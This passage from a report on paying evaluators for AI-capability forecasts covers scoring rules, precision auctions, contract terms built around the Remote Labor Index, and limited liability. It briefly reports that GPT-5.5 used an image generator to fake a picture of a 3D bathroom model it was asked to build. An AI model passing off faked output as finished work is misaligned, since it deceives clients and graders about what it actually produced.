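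Bidders can't be sure of winning, though, and the losers get nothing for their research. In simulations with 20 bidders and 100,000 repetitions, the auction picked the same winner as an auction with known qualities more than 95% of the time once the required precision exceeded about 50. At that precision, research cost each bidder about 0.075 on average. The winner's expected profit was less than 1, so a typical bidder with a one-in-twenty chance of winning could expect to gain less than 0.05 and would do better to stay out.

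## Choosing the outcome that settles the payment

A scoring rule needs an outcome that everyone will accept once it is known. A rain gauge is enough to settle a rain forecast, but an AI system's test score depends on who ran the test, which tools the system had and how much it could spend. The buyer has to fix these details before anyone bids. The mechanism papers take the outcome as given, so they don't explain how to do this.

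The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the details matter. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for the company's new model.

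### Writing the event

Suppose the regulator uses this index instead of its own held-out test. The event in the contract might look like this, with illustrative figures.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Any AI agent on public sale by 30 June 2027, with its normal safeguards on |
| Test | The index's 230 private projects, as they stand on the day of signing |
| Tools and spending | The developer's own agent software, control of a desktop computer, and up to 24 hours and $150 per project, at whichever effort setting does best on the ten public projects |
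| Pass mark | Judges accept the work on at least 60% of the projects tested, with at least 200 tested |
| Date | Testing ends on 30 September 2027 |
| Resolver | A named laboratory with no stake in the forecast, using the majority verdict of three human judges |

Changing only the contract's end date can reverse the payment. Suppose that in late 2025 the regulator had asked whether any agent would score at least 20%, and an evaluator had reported a probability of 0.8. If the contract had ended on 31 July 2026, when the best published score was about 16%, the evaluator would have owed $1.2 million before the fee. If it had ended four months later, the evaluator would have received $1.2 million. The contract also needs separate dates for the system's release and for the test, because judging takes time.

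Naming a model isn't enough to define the system being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had filters that caught many prompts on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Depending on how the tester used the model, it refused those prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the score on one set of graduate-level science questions was 93.18% when the tester counted the weaker model's answers and 55.56% when the tester counted refusals as failures. A regulator interested in what customers can do should test the product with its filters on, while one worried about theft of the model would want a test without them, which requires the developer's help.

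A system can also become unavailable before testing is finished. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 when testers had scored only 218 of the 240 projects. The first published score, based on those 218, was 16.1%, which Import AI (2026) repeated on 6 July. The final figure is 15.8%. A contract with a pass mark of 16% would have paid out on the first figure but not on the final one. If Fable 5 had failed every unscored project, its score would have been 14.6%.

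If the regulator can't complete the test, it could cancel the contract, but this distorts forecasts if powerful agents are more likely to be withdrawn. Suppose governments withdraw half of the agents that would have passed and none of the others. If an evaluator believes the probability of a pass is 0.8, it should expect 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds, of the surviving contracts to end in a pass, so its best report is 0.67 rather than 0.8. It is usually better to score the projects the testers have finished, as long as they meet some minimum. In Fable 5's case, the missing projects moved the score by only 0.3 points.

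The definition of the outcome needs to state even the number of projects. Mazeika and colleagues say they use the 230 private projects for scoring, but their published scores appear to include the ten public projects too. A score of 2.5% is exactly six projects out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 comes to 2.5%.

### Tools, spending and effort

The index's early and late scores come from different set-ups. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, describes a spending limit of $30 per project. For the July 2026 results, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives limits of $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models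 and a better set-up, and nobody has published how much each contributed. In the original tests, changing only the agent software raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.8% to 1.7%.

Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts, can matter just as much. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on a hard set of coding tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every setting. If a contract had set a 20% pass mark without specifying the effort setting, the resolver's choice of setting would have determined who got paid.

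Requiring maximum effort may not produce a model's best score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports in a correction that the model did best on one business simulation at high effort, not maximum effort. Anthropic's 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index is also labeled "High effort", while most scores in the same table come from the highest setting available. The table has no score for Fable 5.2 on the index at any other setting, so the effect of effort there is unknown. In the example contract, the resolver therefore tries the settings on the public projects first.

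### The pass mark and the resolver

A score of 41.3% on 240 projects means judges accepted about 99. If the pass mark were 40%, or 96 projects, changing four verdicts from accept to reject would turn a pass into a failure. If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the 1.3-point margin over the pass mark is well within sampling error. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for these scores. A buyer that doesn't need a yes-or-no answer can ask for an estimate of the score instead, as in the precision auction. The same four changes would then move the outcome by 1.7 points rather than reverse it.

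Human judges were fairly consistent in the original tests, with 94.4% agreement, but Mazeika and colleagues expect this to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. An automated judge would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety tuned one to match human verdicts on four earlier models, but it scored newer models far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where humans gave 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% where humans gave 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a buyer could use it to decide which of two agents is better, but not whether an agent has reached a pass mark.

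One reason for the failure is that judging the work requires some of the skills under test. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file.

The contract should also name the place where the official result will appear. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page copies its results from the official leaderboards, but its description of current scores as in the low single digits was out of date by July 2026. Anthropic's table doesn't show who judged Fable 5.2's projects, and it refers readers to a separate document for its methods. A regulator that would accept only an independent result has to state that in the contract.

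None of this guarantees that the test measures what the regulator cares about. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including Fable 5.2, attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. "AI can do professional remote work" would not work as the event that settles a contract, because each side could cite a respectable test.

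### Evaluators that run the deciding test

The organisations that run a test are often best able to forecast its results. But an evaluator that has reported 0.8 in the regulator's auction stands to gain or lose $1.2 million depending on the result, a difference of $2.4 million. It can get the result it wants without falsifying anything, by choosing a weaker effort setting, stopping the agent early or being strict about a few borderline projects. The statistical checks used on delivered data wouldn't catch this kind of bias.

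The obvious remedy is to bar the resolver from bidding, pay it the same whatever the result, and keep its judges ignorant of the forecast. The regulator could also let either side have a disputed project judged again by new people. (Outsiders may still try to bribe the resolver, as they may the evaluator.)

An independent test is expensive, though. At $150 a project, testing one agent on 230 projects could cost up to $34,500 in model charges. Evaluations in the original study took an average of 11.4 minutes, so three judges per project would need about 131 hours. The regulator expected to gain only $25,000 from its auction, so it couldn't afford to commission a test just to settle the payment. It would do better to use a test that someone else is already paying for, and accept that the organisation running it can't bid.

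### What a failed test leaves open

A passed test shows that an agent can do the work, provided nobody cheated, but an agent that fails might have passed with better capability elicitation, as the changes in the index's set-up suggest.

Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 0.8 probability that the best agent is capable of passing, and that the resolver's set-up will bring this out three times in four. The probability of a pass is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the scoring rule rewards a report of 0.6. If the regulator reads this as the probability that the agent is capable, it will underestimate the agent. If the agent then fails, the probability that it was capable all along is still

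(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2) = 0.5.

The regulator can ask evaluators to report separately how often they think the resolver's set-up would miss a real capability, but the test can't score that answer. The regulator could instead let anyone submit an agent set-up before the deadline and use the best result under the same spending limit. A failure would then be more informative, because several teams would have tried and one of them may have been trying to win money. Open entry also requires a larger testing budget and someone to check that entrants haven't written the answers into their software. Even with open entry, the contract should describe the event as a score under stated conditions, never as what the agent "can" do.

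### Tests that leak or wear out

Keeping projects private helps keep a test out of training data, but it can prevent the test from being run. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests under those terms because they would have exposed its private questions. A buyer should therefore check that the resolver and the likely developers accept each other's terms, although a developer can change its terms later.

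Collecting new projects is another defence. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per sample of past work, collected 550 samples and ended up with 240 usable projects. At that price, 550 new samples would cost about $22,600, not including the labour of checking them. The new projects might be easier or harder than the old ones, so the resolver should run one older agent on both sets and adjust the pass mark for any difference in its scores.

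Tests also become less informative as agents approach the maximum score. An index that rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months may not be much use for a three-year forecast. The contract can specify a replacement test and how to convert scores, or the regulator can cancel if no suitable test remains. A chance of cancellation that is independent of the outcome doesn't distort reports, but it weakens the incentive to do research. If that chance were one in four, the $140,000 test from the earlier auction would bring its evaluator an average of $135,000 before the fee instead of $180,000, so it would no longer be worth running. If the regulator knew the chance of cancellation, it could restore the incentive by multiplying all payments by 4/3.

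### Rare and late events

Many buyers care more about accidents than test scores, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose the estimated probability of one is 1%, and research costing $140,000 has a one-in-five chance of raising that estimate to 5% and otherwise rules the accident out. Under the regulator's quadratic payment, with its scale of $2 million, an evaluator would earn an average of $800 from this research. The scale would have to be $350 million to cover the cost. An evaluator that honestly warned of a 5% risk would then owe $840,000 if no accident happened, which would be the case 19 times out of 20.

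A very large payment scale may be justified if the accident would be a disaster, but few evaluators could sign such a contract. A more practical option is to buy a forecast of a more common event that must happen first. Suppose an accident is possible only if some agent passes a hacking test, and the regulator thinks a pass would bring a 5% risk. A forecast that raises the probability of a pass from 20% to 80% then raises the risk of an accident from 1% to 4%. The regulator pays the evaluator according to the test result but has to supply the 5% estimate itself, and that estimate may well be wrong without the contract correcting it.

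The same approach helps with events that are many years away, since the regulator can pay for forecasts of intermediate results. It has to choose those results and their dates carefully. For example, someone who expected slow progress on the Remote Labor Index would have looked much more accurate in July 2026 than in November.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far the regulator's decision hasn't affected whether the event happens. But a forecast of risk often leads to a decision meant to prevent the event. Suppose a developer's board wants to know the probability that a new agent will cause a serious incident within a year. The board offers the same payments as the regulator. If the forecast is below 0.5, it releases the agent immediately. Otherwise, it delays the release to add safeguards. An evaluator finds that the probability is 0.8 with an immediate release and 0.02 with a delay.

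If the evaluator reports 0.8, the board delays, the incident almost certainly doesn't happen, and the evaluator loses an average of $1,152,000 before the fee. If it reports 0.49, the board releases the agent and the evaluator earns an average of $527,800, so the contract pays it to hide the danger. No report can be accurate, because the true probability becomes 0.02 if the evaluator reports 0.5 or more and 0.8 if it reports anything lower.

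The contract could instead ask for the probability of an incident *if the board releases the agent now*, and settle only if the board does so. The question now has a correct answer, but the forecaster still has an incentive to misreport. An honest report of 0.8 leads to a delay and earns nothing, while a report of 0.49 still earns $527,800. Boutilier credits Othman and Sandholm with the first formal treatment of a buyer that acts on such forecasts and sees the outcome only for the action it takes. Chen and Kash extended their work to more kinds of decision rule.

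Chen and Kash's solution is to give every action some chance of being taken, whatever the forecast, and to divide the payment by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the board releases the agent 5% of the time after a high forecast and 95% of the time after a low one. After a report of 0.8, dividing by 5% makes the payments for a release 20 times as large. The evaluator then has a 4% chance of receiving $24 million, a 1% chance of owing $24 million and a 95% chance of getting nothing. Its honest report therefore earns $720,000 on average, again more than the $527,800 it would average by reporting 0.49.

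This works only if the board follows the random draw, even when that means releasing an agent it thinks has an 80% chance of causing serious harm. No responsible board would do so, and few evaluators could risk owing $24 million. Randomising makes more sense for small, reversible choices, such as which customers get a new feature first.

Boutilier addresses a different problem, in which the evaluator cares which decision the buyer makes. Suppose the evaluator would get $100,000 of consulting work if the regulator starts drafting rules, which it will do after any report above 0.5. An evaluator that believes the probability is 0.45 would lose only about $5,000 in expected score by reporting slightly above 0.5, and would gain the $100,000. Boutilier's compensation rule starts with a proper scoring rule and subtracts the evaluator's benefit from whatever decision the buyer makes. Here the regulator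 would deduct $100,000 if it started drafting, so the evaluator would gain nothing by changing the decision.

The buyer doesn't have to reveal in advance how it will decide. It can promise to deduct whatever benefit the evaluator gets from the eventual decision, if the evaluator can later verify what that decision was. But the buyer must know how much the evaluator would benefit from each possible decision. If it knows each benefit only to within a range of $20,000 and always deducts the midpoint, the evaluator can gain up to $20,000 by misreporting. With the regulator's value curve, the evaluator's best report would then differ from its real belief by at most 0.1.

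The deduction may also discourage evaluators from taking part. An evaluator that expects the regulator to draft rules even without a forecast could decline and keep its $100,000. To make taking part worthwhile whatever the evaluator believes, the regulator would have to raise every payment by $100,000. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts whose interests are small or close to the buyer's.

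This rule doesn't solve the board's problem, because it assumes that the buyer will observe the same outcome whichever decision it makes. The board could come closer to meeting that assumption by asking whether the agent will complete a set of dangerous tasks in a sealed test, rather than whether an incident will follow its release. If the board runs the test before adding any new safeguards, whatever it decides about the release, the forecast can't prevent the outcome that settles the payment. The board would still have to judge how likely the agent's ability is to cause harm, but it would no longer be paying the evaluator to conceal that ability.

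### Payment without an outcome

Sometimes the outcome never becomes known, or arrives too late to be useful. Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2011) give a third version of their precision auction for this case. It chooses evaluators the same way as the version for several suppliers, but scores each one against the combined estimate of the others.

The three evaluators that the regulator hired earlier have precisions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 units, where one unit corresponds to a standard error of 10 points. The first has a standard error of 14.1 points. The other two have a combined precision of 0.7 units, or a standard error of 12.0 points. If all the errors are independent, the gap between the first evaluator's estimate and the other two's combined estimate has a variance of 200 + 143 = 343, so its standard error is 18.5 points.

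An ordinary scoring rule would therefore encourage the first evaluator to understate its precision by claiming a standard error of 18.5 points. Papakonstantinou and colleagues instead let it report 14.1 points and have the buyer add the others' variance when calculating the score. (The paper's explanation adds the precisions at one point, but its proof correctly adds the variances.) The buyer has to leave an evaluator's own estimate out of the combined estimate used to score it, because otherwise the evaluator could exaggerate its precision to pull the combined estimate towards its own.

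Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's older peer prediction method compares each evaluator with every other one separately and averages the payments. Papakonstantinou and colleagues adapted it to unknown costs and compared it with the combined method. Average payments are the same under both methods as when the buyer knows the outcome. In a million simulated auctions for each shortlist length, payments varied least when the buyer knew the outcome. The two methods are identical with two evaluators, but with more, payments varied more under peer prediction than under the combined method, because a single odd estimate affects payments more when the buyer compares evaluators in pairs.

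Under the logarithmic rule, the first evaluator's payment in the example averages $80,000 in every case, with these standard deviations.

| What the buyer compares the estimate with | Standard deviation of the payment |
|---|---|
| The actual outcome | $113,000 |
| The others' combined estimate | $194,000 |
| Each other estimate separately | $213,000 |

The more serious drawback is a weaker guarantee of honesty. Reporting costs truthfully is still a dominant strategy, but reporting the estimate and its precision truthfully is only a Nash equilibrium, so it is guaranteed to be a forecaster's best choice only if the others are honest too.

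All three evaluators could skip the research and submit the same published trend line, while claiming their usual precisions. All the gaps would then be zero, and the regulator would pay them a total of about $489,000, compared with an average of $192,000 for honest work. None of them would gain by doing research alone, because a better estimate would only move it away from the others. They wouldn't need to conspire, since a well-known trend line is easy to agree on. The paper leaves collusion for later work.

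Honest evaluators can also make the same error. Suppose all three had used the Center for AI Safety's automated judge to estimate GPT-5.5's score. They would have agreed on a figure nearly 12 points too high, and comparing their estimates would not have revealed the error. If the regulator had scored them against the human verdicts instead, that error would have cut the first evaluator's average payment from $80,000 to about $26,000.

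Peer scoring therefore fits best where evaluators collect separate evidence, for example by testing the same agent on different projects with different judges. Evaluators forecasting AI progress rarely collect separate evidence because they share benchmarks. If the outcome can be measured but only at high expense, the regulator can avoid peer scoring by measuring it for a random quarter of its contracts and multiplying the payments on those by four. The average payment stays the same and a shared error still costs the evaluators money, but each evaluator must be able to bear losses four times as large.

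## Caps on losses and evaluators who avoid risk

So far, we have assumed that the evaluator can pay whatever it owes and doesn't mind risk. But B, which won the auction at a fee of $25,000, has a 4% chance of reporting a probability of 0.8 for an event that doesn't happen. It would then owe the regulator $1,225,000, on top of the $140,000 it spent on its test.

Braverman and Oshri illustrate the problem with an expert who believes an event has a probability of 0.9. One contract pays 1,000 if the event happens and charges 8,000 if it doesn't. Another pays 889,000 and charges 8,000,000. Both are worth 100 on average, so they are equal in theory, but few experts could afford to sign the second.

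### Evaluators that cannot pay

Losses that the regulator can't collect also change who wins the auction. Suppose a company with only $200,000 in assets enters, planning to do no research and report a probability of 1. If the event happens, it receives $1,280,000 minus the fee. If it doesn't, the company hands over its $200,000 and closes. At the prior of 0.2, this gamble is worth taking at any fee up to $480,000, so the company would outbid B, whose honest bid is $40,000, and the regulator would hire it.

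Shrinking all the payments doesn't solve the problem. B expects $180,000 before the fee and spends $140,000 on its test, so the test won't cover its cost if the regulator pays less than about 78% of the value curve. Even at 78% and with no fee, B would owe about $933,000 after a wrong report of 0.8.

Trimming only the largest losses gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate, as an earlier example showed. Adding the same sum to every payment doesn't work either. In Braverman and Oshri's auction, each evaluator would raise its bid by that sum, and the winner would pay it back through a higher fee, so its possible losses would be as large as before.

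Adding a fixed sum to every payment would do more damage in the precision auction because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn, bidders would no longer report their costs honestly. Suppose evaluators D and E have costs of $100,000 and $150,000 per unit of precision. Under the spherical rule, a contract based on D's costs can leave the winner owing $300,000. If the regulator adds $300,000 to every payment, E can claim lower costs than D, win the contract and expect a profit of about $262,000. Without the addition, E would expect to lose about $38,000 by doing this.

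### Writing the limit into the auction

Braverman and Oshri's own solution is to rule out reports that could cost the evaluator more than it can pay. If an evaluator can pay at most M, the regulator's value curve lets it report a probability r only if

r² ≤ 0.04 + (M − F) / $2,000,000 and
(1 − r)² ≤ 0.64 + (M − F) / $2,000,000.

With M at $500,000 and F at $25,000, the evaluator can report anything from about 0.063 to 0.527. B's test leads to a report of 0.8 or 0.05, both outside this range. Braverman and Oshri count a test as available only if the evaluator could report every possible result, so B can't use its test. If all three evaluators have the same limit, A wins and pays C's bid of $10,000. The regulator's expected gain falls from $25,000 to $10,000.

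This rule is slightly too strict because B could still run its test and report the nearest permitted number. The contract would then be worth about $11,400 to B. A would still win, but at a fee of $11,400.

The buyer may also have a limit on what it can pay. Braverman and Oshri suggest setting the reserve high enough to keep every possible payment within that limit. If the regulator could pay no more than $1,000,000, the reserve would have to be $280,000, and none of the three evaluators would bid that much. Alternatively, the regulator could ban reports that might lead to a payment above its limit. With F at $25,000, it would have to ban reports above about 0.64.

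### The price of a contract without losses

The strictest form of limited liability is a contract that never charges the evaluator. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, derive the cheapest such contract for a buyer that knows what the research costs and what it might find. The following figures for B's test are an original calculation using their theorem.

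Like the two-bet rule, the contract offers one prize for a correct report above the prior and a smaller one for a correct report below it. An evaluator that skips the test can choose either bet, so the regulator makes both worth the same amount, R, at the prior. If one were worth less, the regulator could raise that prize and reward testing more without paying more to an evaluator that skips the test. The prizes are therefore R / 0.2 and R / 0.8.

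An evaluator that runs the test correctly reports 0.8 in 16% of cases and correctly reports 0.05 in 76%. It expects

0.16 × R / 0.2 + 0.76 × R / 0.8 = 0.8R + 0.95R = 1.75R.

Running the test adds 0.75R to expected pay. That increase has to cover the test's $140,000 cost, so R is $186,667. The regulator pays $933,333 for a correct high report and $233,333 for a correct low one. Its expected payment is 1.75R, or $326,667.

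B's research is worth only $180,000 to the regulator, so the regulator doesn't buy it. By the same formula, A's test would cost about $110,000 for research worth $60,000, and C's would cost $42,000 for research worth $20,000. A no-loss contract with any of the three would cost the regulator more than the research is worth.

The extra expense is R, the amount an evaluator could expect to receive for doing nothing. In B's case, it raises the price to 2.33 times the cost of the research, so a no-loss contract would make sense only if the test were worth at least that much. The price would be far higher under the quadratic rule, where the smallest contract that would motivate B to run the test pays about $1.45 million on average without a deduction.

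### The V-shaped rule

The two-bet rule best motivates research when payments have a ceiling. Li and colleagues call it V-shaped because a graph of the evaluator's expected pay against its belief forms a V with its lowest point at the prior. With a prior of 0.2 and a ceiling of $933,333, the rule is identical to B's no-loss contract.

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the research leads to a posterior of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. With a ceiling of $100,000, the V-shaped rule pays $100,000 if the evaluator picks the correct side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise.

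| Rule | Expected pay without research | Expected pay with research | Most the research can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped | $50,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Quadratic | $75,000 | $84,000 | $9,000 |

The quadratic rule pays more in both cases, but most of that money is wasted, because an evaluator could earn it by just reporting the prior. Under any proper rule, expected pay is a convex curve in the evaluator's belief, and the ceiling limits the total change in that curve's slope. The V-shaped rule makes the whole change at the prior, so any movement in belief away from it pays as much as possible. The quadratic rule spreads the change evenly from 0 to 1, and much of it lies beyond the posteriors that the research produces.

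The gap is wider for research that changes beliefs less. If the posteriors were 0.45 and 0.55, the V-shaped rule would motivate research costing up to $5,000, and the quadratic rule only up to $250. Li and colleagues prove that if the V-shaped rule can motivate research costing a share c of the ceiling, then in the worst case the quadratic rule can motivate only research costing up to a share c². Both examples are worst cases.

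The V-shaped rule rewards the evaluator only for choosing the correct side of the prior, which is a serious drawback for a buyer that needs a specific probability. An evaluator that believes the probability is 0.8 loses nothing by reporting 0.51 or 0.99. Mixing in the quadratic rule helps here too. If the quadratic rule determines 10% of the payment, the buyer can still motivate research costing up to $27,900, and an evaluator that believes the probability is 0.8 expects to lose $400 by reporting 0.6.

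The buyer also has to put the point of the V at the evaluator's actual prior. Suppose the buyer puts it at 0.5, but the evaluator's prior is 0.85 and no result could bring that below 0.5. The evaluator would then make the same bet with or without the research.

### Evaluators that dislike risk

An evaluator that can afford a loss may still want to avoid it. In the earlier example from Liu and Saona, the analyst believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success. An honest report earns 81.25 on average but only 43.75 if the project fails, while a report of 0.5 earns 75 whether or not it succeeds. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst would report 0.5, so the quadratic rule is not proper for that analyst.

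Liu and Saona model risk aversion with exponential utility, which means an evaluator's wealth doesn't affect its attitude to a gamble. Applying the same model to the regulator's auction shows the effect of moderate caution. The bids below, again from an original calculation, assume each evaluator would only just accept an even chance of winning $2 million or losing about $1 million.

| Evaluator | Bid if indifferent to risk | Bid if risk-averse |
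|---|---|---|
| A | $25,000 | $7,200 |
| B | $40,000 | No bid |
| C | $10,000 | $5,500 |

A wins and pays $5,500, so the regulator loses its best evaluator and more than three-quarters of its expected gain. Even if B ran its test and came to believe the probability was 0.8, it would report only about 0.63. This contract pulls cautious evaluators' reports towards the prior of 0.2, where the payment is the same whatever happens, whereas the ordinary quadratic rule pulls them towards 0.5.

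A buyer that knows how risk-averse the evaluator is can correct for it. It starts with a proper rule and expresses each payment as a share, s, of the maximum. It then replaces s with

−ln(1 − s + s × e^(−t)) / t,

where t measures risk aversion. This is the certain payment that the evaluator values as much as a lottery ticket with a probability s of winning the maximum. Honesty is then the best policy again. When payments have a ceiling, Liu and Saona find that the rule that best motivates research still offers one bet for each side of the prior, with payments that depend only on the prior and on t.

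A buyer who doesn't know t can learn very little from payments that depend only on the report and the outcome. Liu and Saona prove that every useful rule that stays proper at all levels of risk aversion pays one amount if the outcome the evaluator called more likely occurs, and a lower amount otherwise. From such a rule, the buyer learns only whether the evaluator thinks the event is more likely than not. The regulator could not tell a probability of 0.05 from one of 0.2.

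Risk aversion can sometimes encourage research, because research can make the payment less risky. In another of Liu and Saona's examples, the prior is 0.5, the research leads to a posterior of 0.25 or 0.75, and the evaluator wins a prize of 1 for choosing the correct side. A risk-neutral evaluator would pay up to 0.25 for the research, and a moderately risk-averse one up to 0.263. An extremely risk-averse evaluator would pay nothing, because they care only about the worst case, which the research can't rule out.

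### Whether people answer honestly

A buyer who doesn't know how risk-averse a forecaster is can pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, propose drawing a random number between 0 and 1 after the outcome is known. The forecaster wins if the squared error of the forecast is below that number, so smaller errors win more often. Since there are only two possible payments, anyone who prefers the larger one should maximise the chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. The analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 would win 81.25% of the time by reporting 0.75 and 75% of the time by reporting 0.5.

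Hossain and Okui tested the binarized rule in a laboratory, using events whose probabilities the participants could know. Participants reported probabilities closer to the true ones under this rule than under the quadratic rule. When they reported an average instead, the two rules did equally well.

Each participant in that experiment used both rules, which might have hinted at what the researchers were looking for. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each rule to a separate group. They told 120 participants how many of the 100 balls in each urn were red (10, 25, 50, 75 or 90) and asked for the probability of drawing a red one. On the urns other than the one with 50 red balls, risk-averse participants missed the true probability by an average of 9 percentage points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule. Other participants' errors did not differ significantly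 between the rules. Even an average error of 9 points is large, because participants knew exactly how many balls were red.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that the binarized rule itself can cause misreporting. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. The instructions said that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. One group also saw the chances of winning for each report, a second group did not, and a third saw them and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning.

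| What participants saw | False reports |
|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% |
| Chances of winning, with a calculator | 32.5% |
| No figures | 21.7% |

In the group that saw the chances without a calculator, 85% of participants misreported at least once in ten rounds. When the true chance was not 50%, their false reports tended to move towards 50%. This tendency disappeared in the group that saw no figures. In another group, which learned its chances of winning only from feedback after each round, the share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards 50%.

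Danz and colleagues point out that misreporting can lower the chance of winning only slightly. If the true chance is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. But it raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% when the less likely urn comes up, which appeals to people who want to hedge. Participants' measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

A research organisation in the regulator's auction has much more reason than the student to calculate how its report affects its expected payment. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 would cost the organisation $20,000 on average, compared with about 8 cents for the student. It can also hire someone who understands scoring rules. But higher stakes also strengthen the motive for hedging. The regulator can't copy the treatment that worked best in Pittsburgh, because evaluators have to see the payment formula to know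 what to bid.

Complicated payment rules may not be worth using when the stakes are small. In a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, described in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, theoretically sound payment rules did not always produce better answers online than simply asking. But that finding concerns people who already know the answer, and a buyer of forecasts also has to pay for research.

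### Bonds

Collecting the money in advance is the most direct protection against evaluators that can't pay. The mechanism papers don't analyse bonds or insurance, so the following assessment is this report's own.

For the contract B won, the bond would have to be $1,225,000. Suppose tying up money costs B 5% a year more than the deposit earns. The bond then costs B $61,250 a year, which is more than the $40,000 of net research value, so B would not bid.

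A much smaller bond is enough if the regulator changes the payments. If it knew B's costs, it could collect a deposit of $186,667 and then offer the prizes from the no-loss contract. B's expected pay, minus the deposit, would be $140,000. B could lose at most the deposit on the contract, and tying up that money would cost B about $9,300 a year.

The regulator could also auction this contract without knowing anyone's costs. It would publish the two prizes, and the evaluators would bid an entry fee, payable immediately. If we ignore the cost of tying up money, A would bid $239,167, C $235,000 and B $186,667, so A would win and pay C's bid. The regulator would pay A an average of $274,167 in prizes, for a net cost of $39,167. Since A's research is worth $60,000, the regulator would gain $20,833, only slightly less than in the original auction. Nobody could default, because the winner owes nothing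 after paying the fee.

But B loses this auction, and the regulator's gain depends on the size of the prizes. If the prizes were three times as large, B would win, but the regulator would pay $12,500 more than the research was worth. The value curve avoids this problem because the regulator gains F whoever wins. A buyer might still prefer the entry fee, since a bond of more than a million dollars would exclude most research organisations.

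### Insurance and backers

Insurance can restore the incentive to gamble. If an insurer covers all losses above $200,000, the evaluator is in the same position as the company with only $200,000, and it can profit by reporting 1 without doing any research. The insurer would have to check that the evaluator had done the research, but the regulator used a scoring rule because it couldn't check this itself.

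A backer that takes a share of both gains and losses has a similar problem. If it takes 90% of the payments, B keeps an average of only $18,000 before the fee and has no reason to spend $140,000 on the test. The arrangement works if the backer also pays 90% of the research costs and can verify that B spent the money on the test. A parent university or a foundation with staff in the laboratory might manage this, but an ordinary insurer probably couldn't.

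### Spreading payment over many questions

An evaluator can also reduce its risk by forecasting many questions with smaller stakes on each. B's payment in the original auction has a standard deviation of about $520,000. Suppose the same $140,000 test were equally informative about 25 questions, each with one twenty-fifth of the stakes. B would expect the same total pay, but if the questions were independent, the standard deviation of that total would fall to about $104,000.

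Questions about AI progress are rarely independent, since a faster or slower year affects most of them at once. If the correlation between the payments were 0.5, the standard deviation would be about $375,000 with 25 questions, and adding more questions could not bring it below $368,000. The regulator would do better to mix different kinds of questions, such as how well agents perform, what they cost and how many companies use them, as long as the same research helps answer all of them.

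When payments are capped, scoring each question separately wastes much of the incentive. Suppose research covers ten yes-or-no questions with priors of 0.5, and has an independent one-in-ten chance of settling each. With $100,000 split evenly between ten V-shaped rules, the research adds only $5,000 to expected pay. Li and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator choose, after the research, which one question will count. With the full $100,000 on that question, the research has a 65% chance of settling at least one answer the evaluator can choose, which raises expected pay from $50,000 to about $82,600, a gain of $32,600.

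This assumes that the evaluator researches all ten questions or none. If it can research only some of them, it has a reason to stop as soon as it knows one answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) covers that case with a rule that requires several correct answers instead of one. Either rule gives the evaluator little reason to be careful about the questions it doesn't choose, so a buyer that needs all ten forecasts should still pay something for each.

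## Where the assumptions about research costs fail

B's bid of $40,000 is right only if its test costs $140,000 and is as informative as B expects. Braverman and Oshri's model assumes that each evaluator has its own list of possible tests, knows what each test costs and how far the results might move its probability estimate, starts from the same prior as its rivals, and does its research after winning the contract. People who evaluate AI systems often work under different conditions.

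### Costs that come to light after the bid

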